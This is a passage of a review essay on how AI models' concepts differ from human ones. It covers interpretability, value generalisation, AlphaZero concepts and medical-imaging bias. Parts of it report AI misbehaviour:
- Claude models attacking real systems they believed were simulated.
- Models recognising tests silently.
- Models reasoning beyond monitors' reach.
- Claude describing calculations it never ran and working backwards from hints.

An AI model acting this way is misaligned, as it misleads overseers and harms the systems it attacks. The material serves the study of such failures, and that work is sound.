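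*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used the same theory and got a mixed result. For each of six types of moral concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Each classifier's weights give a direction in the model's representation, and two directions are related if their cosine similarity is well above zero. The average similarity was about 0.26 between the moral concerns and 0.013 between a comparable set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore represent the six concerns as distinct but related.

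The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping, but the test had little power to detect it. There are only ten ways to split six things into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. Each classifier also had only 32 pairs of sentences to learn from.

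These findings can be reconciled in two ways. A model can distinguish care from loyalty but represent poorly which acts are typical of each. A classifier can also detect a distinction that is too weak to affect a similarity score much. "Human-like moral concepts" covers several properties, and a model may have only some of them.

A model may also represent a moral distinction without using it. Chatbots often judge the same event differently when its description changes. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that before instruction tuning, a classifier could already read this framing from a model's activations, but the framing had no causal effect on the model's judgement. Instruction tuning changed how later steps read the same representation, so that it did affect the judgement. A distance score computed only on the representation could miss this change, even though it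 alters the judgements that users see.

### Images on which robust models disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether image models that are hard to fool have human-like categories, as one might hope if such categories make a model harder to fool. Their models had gone through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on slightly altered images until small changes to the pixels seldom affect its answer.

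Ordinary photographs are a poor test, because most good models label them correctly and therefore agree with people and with one another. The researchers used controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models give confident but different answers. They chose two models and two categories, such as lion and race car, and searched the range of a program that generates natural-looking images for one that minimised

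−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B),

where p₁(A) is the probability that the first model gives to category A, and p₂(B) is the probability that the second gives to category B. The sum is close to zero only if the first model is nearly certain of A and the second nearly certain of B. People then choose between A and B, and at most one of the models can agree with them. The method is efficient because every image separates the two models, while thousands of ordinary photographs might not.

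Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 such images from all six pairings of four robust models. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image. On images made to target it, each model predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The figures near 50% are less surprising because the two targeted models give opposite answers on every image. Whichever category a person chooses, exactly one model agrees with the person, so the scores across the four models have to average 50%, and they do. The same is true of the images that all ten people classified alike, on which the models scored 45.3% to 54.5%. An average of 50% on those images doesn't measure how far the models are from people.

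The design did not fix in advance how the scores would be divided among the four models. One model could have been right most of the time, which would have lowered the other three models' scores. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would have left the others averaging about 38%. In the real data, no model stood out. Each of the four therefore makes confident errors of its own, and none is close to human categorisation on these images.

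A fairer test used 17 other robust models, which played no part in making or choosing the images.

| Who is compared with whom | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 models with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 models with another | 67.2% |

The comparison between individual people is the right one here, because a majority vote predicts people better than any one person does. The gap of 14 percentage points is substantial (95% confidence interval: 11.9 to 16.0). The models also differed from one another about as much as they differed from people, so they do not seem to share a non-human way of sorting these pictures.

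The comparison is still somewhat unfair because the researchers searched for images that mislead robust models but not for images that mislead particular people, which would be far harder. The 17 models are also robust, so they may share some of the weaknesses that the search found. The 67.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would agree with people on ordinary pictures.

Among the 17 models, the more robust ones did not match people significantly better. With so few models, though, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

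None of this contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that more human-like categories bring robustness, which could be true even if a model can become robust in other ways. Their study also concerns disguised requests to chatbots, while the other concerns small changes to pixels. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only very close to its training images, and elsewhere the boundaries between categories can fall anywhere. Good robustness of this kind is therefore little evidence that a model's categories resemble people's.

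Reznik and colleagues did not measure harm, and confusing a lion with a race car in an artificial image may never hurt anyone. Their method could still be useful for safety. For example, one could search for photographs on which the mushroom app and a second app disagree about whether a mushroom is edible. At least one app would be wrong about each photograph, and a mycologist could say which. The search could not find errors that both apps make.

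### How training on one value changes others

Developers train chatbots to follow a list of values, and training on one value often affects the others. For example, training a model to be warmer can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite. Their own study, introduced in the section on deployment risk, asked whether developers can predict such effects before training.

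For the comparison, they trained copies of each model on 49 of the 66 values, one value per copy. They used two common training methods, one based on pairs of better and worse answers and the other on examples of good answers. Another language model then scored how far each copy acted on each value. If a is the score before training and a′ the score after it, the spread to that value is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

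Suppose training a model on honesty raises its score for protecting privacy from 0.6 to 0.8. Then G is 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5.

To predict G, Liu and colleagues had the untrained model process answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This gives a direction for each value, called a persona vector. The best activation-based methods, including this one, produced the correlation of 0.45 reported earlier, compared with 0.05 for written descriptions.

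That gap is only a rough measure of the difference between what values mean to a model and what they mean to people, because a program compared the descriptions and its numbers only approximate human meaning. When the researchers gave the program examples of answers that supported or opposed each value, its predictions improved substantially, although the activations still did better. So part of the activations' advantage came from information about how values apply in particular cases, which people could use too. To measure what the values mean to people, researchers could show them such examples and ask which other values the training would change.

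The models did agree with one another. Across models and training methods, the similarities between values in one trained model correlated with those in another at 0.84 on average. If that holds more widely, developers could study the spread of values in a small model before training a large one. The agreement also means that these models would probably all be at a similar distance from any given group of people, so comparing those distances would be of little use for predicting which models would generalise badly.

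In the same study, Liu and colleagues also tested robustness. They trained versions of one model on 64 sets of six values and called a set coherent if the persona vectors of its values pointed in similar directions. They then inserted text that went against the values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its trained values. Models trained on more coherent sets did so more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When coherence was measured from written descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance. The result does not show that coherence causes robustness, because sets of similar values may also be easier to learn.

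The coherence score compares a model's representations of several values with each other, not with a person's, and it still predicted a safety-relevant behaviour. A developer could calculate the score before training and change the list of values if it was low, though raising it by dropping every value that conflicts with the rest might remove some that users need.

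## Concepts that people do not have

The experiments in the previous section tested whether models share concepts that people already have, such as "dog" or "fairness". A model may also use distinctions that nobody has thought to draw, and researchers would not find those by working from a list of human concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the possibilities with sets. Let C_M be the concepts a machine understands and C_H the concepts its human interpreter understands. The set C_M \ C_H then contains the machine's concepts that the person lacks. Within it lies a smaller set, C_A, of alien concepts. These matter to the model's computation, but nobody can effectively translate them into human terms:

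C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H.

A concept is alien only if no teaching or description gets people close enough to understanding it, so an unfamiliar concept is not necessarily alien. A beginner lacks the mycologist's concept of a volva, the sac at the base of a death cap's stem, but can learn it in an afternoon. Other concepts can be described only approximately. Suppose the best description of some feature in the mushroom app is "looks old", and people who rely on that description correctly predict whether the feature is active for 80% of photographs. The description is useful, but the feature is not the same as the human concept of age.

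How closely a translation must match the original concept depends on its purpose. An 80% match may be enough for finding a bug but not for deciding what to eat. A failed translation doesn't prove that a better one is impossible, so it is much easier to show that a concept is teachable than that it is alien.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand everything important to an AI system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. A weaker version covers only most of what is important. They do not argue for either version, but they think research on the inner workings of models can succeed only if the weaker one is true.

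### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts could still be read from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that people lack.

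They treated a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones and looked for a direction such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the better and the worse continuation. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries. Such a direction picks out something that the better plan has more of throughout.

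Most candidates failed a test of teachability. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and computed

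novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if this number was positive however many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters, all of whom have held a world championship title, took the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

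| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Each part of the plan is familiar to strong players, but the combination surprised them. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two.

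The improvement is encouraging but less certain than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their own counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The human test also had no control group. When they trained early versions of AlphaZero, they included a comparison with random positions from its games, and training on those helped much less. Without such a comparison for people, the test cannot rule out that the grandmasters simply learned to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players of this standard already look for such moves.

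The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers discarded every candidate that failed the teachability test. The discarded candidates aren't evidence of alien concepts either, since many were probably familiar or applied to only one position. The novelty score is also limited because it compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it as too risky against a human opponent.

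### Coining words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples alone, which makes them hard to discuss. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings of those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both words express human concepts to the model. A third word, good_M, stands for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people can study which answers the model favours.

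A word is short and combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". A new word may also keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

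Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, but think it would often be too cumbersome to use. Their examples include the Dutch "gezelligheid", which English speakers can only roughly translate as a warm, cosy sociability. The proposal helps most with concepts that people could learn anyway, because a label for an alien concept would let people refer to it without understanding it.

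### Whether models are converging

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself as models improve. The related Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

Their evidence came mainly from neighbour overlap. For each item, a researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each model and computes the share that the two models have in common. If two of the three images closest to a photograph of a chanterelle in one mushroom app are also among the three closest in another, the overlap for that photograph is 2/3. The average overlap between image and language models grew with the models' capability.

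In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. First, CKA's chance level rises with the number of dimensions, as Rahbar also reported. Neighbour overlap has little of this problem, since its chance level for n items is only k/(n − 1). Second, when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, deeper models have more chances to produce a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

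To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeated the procedure with the items shuffled and counted only levels of similarity that shuffled data rarely produced. The apparent convergence in CKA largely disappeared. Models still had similar sets of neighbours for each item, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which holds that models converge only in which items are close to each other.

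Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from properties of each model on its own. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

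Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of test items. Another group found that it drops sharply on larger test sets and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to scale. Among ten photographs, the nearest neighbour of a chanterelle may be the only other yellow mushroom. Among 10,000, there may be a hundred near-identical chanterelles, and two models can easily disagree about which is closest while agreeing on every distinction that matters to a forager. In several of their tests, overlap stayed nearly stable when they increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion to the test set.

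*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates relations between items from exact distances, and tests for large-scale agreement using a network of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local evidence.

This debate is about agreement between models, which could converge on a distinction that no person could grasp. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, because those machines will do things that people cannot yet do. But a superhuman system may get its results by combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as AlphaZero often did, so the gap need not widen. If models do converge, a translation that people worked out for one model might carry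 over to others.

### An argument that some concepts lie beyond description

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, concentrate on concepts that people cannot adequately express. They write M for the distinctions a model represents and uses, and H for those among them that people can adequately interpret. The remainder, X = M \ H, contains what they call xeno-representations. It corresponds closely to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's alien concepts. Their formal argument has four steps:

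1. Treat a model's activations as exact real numbers, so that the model has infinitely many possible internal states.
2. Call any set of these states a property. One property of the mushroom app is the set of states in which it treats a mushroom as poisonous.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols, in words, mathematics or computer code. One could arrange all such strings in a numbered list, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on.
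4. No such list can cover every property. Pick a different state zₙ for each number n, and form the set that contains zₙ exactly when the property described by Dₙ does not. This set differs from every property on the list, so some properties have no finite description.

The argument is valid, but it applies equally to a thermostat. If temperature varies continuously, the thermostat's states also have properties that nobody can describe, yet the only property it uses is "below 20 degrees".

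Another difficulty is that a real model is a finite program with a finite list of parameters, so any distinction it computes has a finite description, namely the code and parameters that compute it. Pierucci and colleagues count code as description, so nothing a real model computes is beyond description in the sense of the argument.

The remaining problem is how long a description must be. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a real model has only finitely many states, but point out that N states still have 2ᴺ properties. Ten on/off units, for example, have 1,024 states. Fewer than one in 16 million of the properties of those states has a description shorter than 1,000 bits, and simply listing yes or no for every state takes 1,024 bits. But training doesn't pick properties at random. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, models generalise by exploiting regularities, and regularities make shorter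 descriptions possible. Counting properties doesn't show whether people could follow those descriptions.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows only that trained models could contain concepts people do not have, and that only experiments can show whether they do. Their examples are hypothetical. One is a feature that makes distant words more likely to share a certain letter, but it doesn't fit their own definition because, as they say, people could describe it completely.

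Researchers may have found so few alien concepts because of how they search for them. Most methods start with a human label, such as "refusal" or "sentiment", and look for activity that matches it. Even methods that need no labels are usually judged by how well they find features that people can name. Finding so few alien concepts is therefore only weak evidence that they are absent, though it is no evidence that they are present.

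### Locating a concept without interpreting it

Researchers can study a representation before they know what it means. Suppose direction 17 in the mushroom app's activations is strong for certain photographs, and no mycologist can say what the photographs have in common. Researchers can still record when it is strong. They can also change it and watch the app's answer. If Z is the strength of the direction and Y the answer, the direction has a causal effect when

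P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of merely observing it. Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing the result with equally large changes in random directions, and confirming it on data that played no part in the search. A direction becomes a candidate xeno-representation if its location and effects are stable while every attempt to explain it fails or gives a different answer.

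This would be enough to suppress direction 17, or to trigger an alarm when it is strong, but not to tell when the app applies the concept wrongly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a definition on which a pattern represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. People can't check direction 17 for such mistakes without some idea of what it represents, so they would have to check the app's final answers instead.

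### Translating activations into text

Tools that turn activations into text have improved quickly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

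The mismatch may not measure how much of a concept is lost in translation, because a poor match may only mean that the translator is weak. A good match may also mislead, because the training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions. In principle, the two copies could pass information through details of wording that mean nothing to a human reader.

The descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* stresses why such checks are necessary: the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the researcher examines.

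Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies words that a model's activations make it more likely to write later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably detects intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. The lens can only show existing words, so a concept that people do not have would presumably appear as a few loosely related words or not at all. These tools are best at revealing familiar concepts that a model uses but doesn't mention.

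*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic runs monitors based on translated activations, but its interpretability team said in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute reported the same month that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

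### When unnamed concepts matter for safety

Safety monitors look for things that people can specify, such as deception, manipulation or power seeking. Pierucci and colleagues argue that these categories may not cover every distinction that guides a model's actions. They discuss incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems in tests they had been told were simulated. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring the model's beliefs from its written reasoning alone. The case shows that a readable explanation may leave out what drives an action, although Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that it involved a concept people lack.

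AI agents may be more likely to develop alien concepts when they are trained to cooperate with one another. In experiments that Pierucci and colleagues cite, agents that started with ordinary language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for success at a shared task. People may still be able to translate the resulting language, but the reward gives agents no reason to keep it translatable.

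An unnamed concept contributes to harm through oversight when it separates cases that people treat as the same, because testers tend not to test each case when several look alike. Suppose the app is unreliable when direction 17 is strong. The developer can test for this without understanding the direction, by collecting photographs on which it is strong and asking a mycologist to identify the mushrooms.

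## Telling harmful divergence from harmless abstraction

A safety team can test whether any measured gap is dangerous, even when nobody can name the concept behind it. Six tests each check one premise of the argument that a gap poses a risk, and a seventh checks the whole argument.

### A test for each premise

| Step | Points to harm | Points to harmlessness | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the gap with random networks and with the gap between two people | The model differs from people far more than they differ from one another | The model differs from a person no more than another person does | An untrained network gets the same score |
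| 2. Find the items that drive the gap | A wrong answer on them would hurt someone | They have no bearing on the intended use | The test set has no items on which safety depends |
| 3. Alter the part of the model that differs | Harmful answers appear or disappear | Answers stay the same, and no other part has taken over | A random change of equal size has the same effect |
| 4. Build or collect inputs on which the model and people disagree | Users often send such inputs | A large sample of real use contains almost none | All the examples are artificial |
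| 5. Score the model and people against the facts | The model is wrong more often | The model is right at least as often | Nobody has an independent record of the right answers |
| 6. Ask overseers to predict the model's answers | They trust it where it is wrong, or overrule it where it is right | They know when to rely on it | The test contains only easy inputs |
| 7. Close the gap in one copy of the model | Harm falls further than in a control copy | Harm stays the same or rises | The gap stays open, or the control improves just as much |

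The direct route to harm requires all six premises, so one clear result in the harmlessness column rules it out. An uninformative result does not, though a team under pressure to release a model could easily mistake it for a pass. A team also doesn't have to follow the steps in order, since dangerous errors on real inputs justify withdrawing a model however much its understanding differs from people's.

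The baselines take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test against B random networks can give a p-value as low as 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 to be possible.

The team can find the items that contribute most to a gap by splitting the score into its parts. With Spearman's ρ, each pair of items adds its squared rank difference, d², to a total. Model S has a total of 64, and two pairs contribute 25 each. One of these pairs is the edible field mushroom and the poisonous jack-o'-lantern, which S treats as the most alike of all six pairs. Model T has a total of 58, and three pairs contribute 16 each. T keeps both edible species far from their poisonous look-alikes and puts the two edible species together. The two models differ from people by similar amounts, but the list of pairs shows that S is the more worrying one.

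Altering a component without changing the network's output can mislead researchers about whether that component matters. *The Dead Salmons* describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have removed. If the app detects dead leaves in two ways, removing either one may leave every answer unchanged, even though the app relies on dead leaves completely. The team could remove both if it knows about both, but editing the photographs is simpler, because putting the same mushroom on a different background affects every pathway at once.

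Disputed inputs can come from a search, like the controversial images described earlier, or from a sample of what users send. A search can find possible disagreements, but a sample is needed to measure how common they are. The right answers should come from something like a laboratory test of each mushroom, because a panel of foragers would mark T wrong for many of the warnings that could save a life.

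In a test of oversight, people predict what the app will say about a photograph before they see its answer. Most of the photographs must be disputed ones, because if the app is right about 99% of ordinary photographs, someone who always expects the right answer will predict the app's answer 99% of the time without knowing when it fails.

### Networks that add on a circle

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock, on which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy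 on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers then worked out how the network finds its answers. It uses five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Writing w for 2πk/113, it does the following for each one:

1. It places the numbers a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, recording the sine and cosine of each.
2. It combines them into the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
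3. It computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. This equals 1, its highest value, when c is correct.

Finally, the network adds up the results for the five values of k and picks the answer with the highest total. One circle would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five circles weighted equally, that answer totals about 1.4 and the right one totals 5.

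This arrangement of numbers is very different from a person's. On the circle for k = 14, the number 8 sits right next to 0, while 1 is about 45 degrees away. The representational distance between this arrangement and a person's would probably be large if it were based on how close people think two numbers are.

The network also relies on the unfamiliar part to produce its answers. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its loss, a measure of error, fell by 70%. The difference therefore affects behaviour, as the third step requires, and the next question is whether that behaviour is good. Anyone can check this, because a computer can run all 12,769 questions and list every mistake. The network answered new questions well only after it had learned the circular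 method and shed much of what it had memorised. Removing that method to make the network more like people would ruin its performance.

Researchers reached this verdict before they fully understood the network. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how its middle layer computes the products of sines and cosines, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later supplied a formal proof. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out axioms that an explanation of a network should satisfy, and finds that the original paper gave evidence for two of them but none for two others. Neither gap casts doubt on the network's answers, because all of them can be checked directly.

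*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which networks trained on modular addition under different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms, including two that researchers call the "clock" and the "pizza". A large distance between a clock network and a pizza network would reflect a real difference, but it would give no reason to trust either network less.

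This case is unusually easy because most useful systems have too many inputs to check them all. It still shows that a system can be right because it sorts its inputs in a way nobody would have chosen.

### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Language models also add numbers in ways that people do not expect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, followed which of its features activate which others, and tested their account by altering features in the original model.

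Researchers found two calculations running side by side when a model added two numbers. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

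Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers an explanation for the mismatch between how the model does arithmetic and how it describes its method. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations, where the model has to add a journal's volume number to the year before its founding to predict the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues intervened by replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

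Other models show a related pattern. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that several open models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a position along a line with one around a circle. Removing the helix from a layer harmed addition about as much as removing the whole layer. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal role, so the method does not find a working helix in just any data.

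The model's sums are easy to check with a calculator, and its answer to 36 + 59 matches the one people give. Its strategy is also partly familiar, because it uses memorized one-digit sums, as many people do. Lindsey and colleagues do not compare the model's explanation with people's accounts of their own mental arithmetic, so their study doesn't show whether the model is worse than people at describing how it adds.

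The explanation matters for oversight. Suppose the model's rough estimate came out at 88 instead of 92. The nearest number ending in 5 would then be 85, which is also what a person gets by forgetting to carry the 1. A teacher who had read the model's explanation would probably diagnose a carrying mistake and set exercises on carrying, when the real fault is a poor estimate.

Such a misunderstanding does little harm in arithmetic but could do much more elsewhere. Anthropic reports that when Claude was asked to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When it had a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead to the hinted answer. If the hint is wrong, an auditor who checks only whether the steps look sensible may approve a wrong answer.

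So the model's divergence from the school method of adding looks harmless, but the divergence between its method and its explanation can defeat oversight. Representational distance from people measures neither how accurate the explanation is nor whether anyone relies on it. Developers could separate the two divergences in a matched experiment by training one copy to add by carrying and another to describe its own method accurately, then testing how well people predict each copy's mistakes. The first copy might also help overseers, because carrying would make its explanation true as well as making its method more human-like. But the second copy could help them without adding in a more human-like way.

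Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. For most prompts, then, their method could not have shown whether the model's explanation was true.

### Patient demographics in medical images

Medical imaging is a harder case, because the models encode something that experts cannot see and some patients fare worse than others. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists to judge patients' race from 480 chest X-rays, and the radiologists did barely better than chance. A simple classifier using the activations of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their accompanying reports, identified Black patients with an AUC, or ranking score, of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. CheXzero found disease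 about as accurately as radiologists, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did.

The first step requires this comparison with people, and the gap is real. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit that combines 13 ways of detecting such information, found signs of sex and race even among patients with the same diagnosis, so the signal is not just a by-product of disease. Three of the 13 methods gave a positive result every time, so their results are uninformative. Of the other ten, an average of between three and four detected each attribute in one large set of X-rays.

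A model can encode race without using it in its predictions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, noted that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checking whether the model's fairness changes too.

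In the largest study of this kind, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each model detected either one of three conditions (fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart) or the absence of any disease. The researchers then measured how well a classifier could predict age, sex and race from each model's activations. To measure fairness, they compared how often the model missed illness in different groups. The rates differed by as much as 30% between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

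Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to be less fair. The correlation was 0.82 for age when models judged whether an X-ray showed no disease, and 0.59 for sex when they judged whether it showed a collapsed lung. The researchers caution that a model may encode demographic information without using it, so these correlations alone do not show that the encoding causes the unfairness.

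They also tried to close the gap by training some models to remove demographic information or to give more weight to groups on which the model does badly. This worked well within the Boston data. For enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a 20% gap between the youngest and oldest groups, and the best of the modified models closed it while staying about as accurate. But when judging whether a patient had no disease, fairer models differed more between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched reality.

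Models that were fair in Boston were not reliably fair at other hospitals, although their accuracy carried over well. The researchers tested the models on X-rays from other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and correlated their fairness in Boston with their fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for fairness by age in detecting fluid around the lungs to −0.50 for fairness by sex and race combined in detecting collapsed lungs. It was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three more.

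A safety team may have to choose a model using only the Boston data. Across 42 tests on outside data, the models that encoded the least demographic information were fairer on average than those with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. A measurement taken inside the model therefore predicted harm in new hospitals better than the harm measured in Boston did. This is good evidence for measuring how easily a classifier can read particular attributes from inside a model, but a general measure of distance from radiologists' concepts might have predicted nothing.

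The study reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for this comparison, which is far too small to come from 42 tests. The study seems to treat 1,000 random resamples of the results as independent data. The direction of the result may well be right, but the p-value doesn't show how certain that direction is.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, carried out the intervention step more directly. They used 230,697 X-rays from the same Boston hospital and six image models that had not originally been trained on them. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they removed the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, trained a new classifier on what was left, and measured how much worse disease detection became.

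| Characteristic | How well a classifier can read it (AUC) | Loss of accuracy after removal (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

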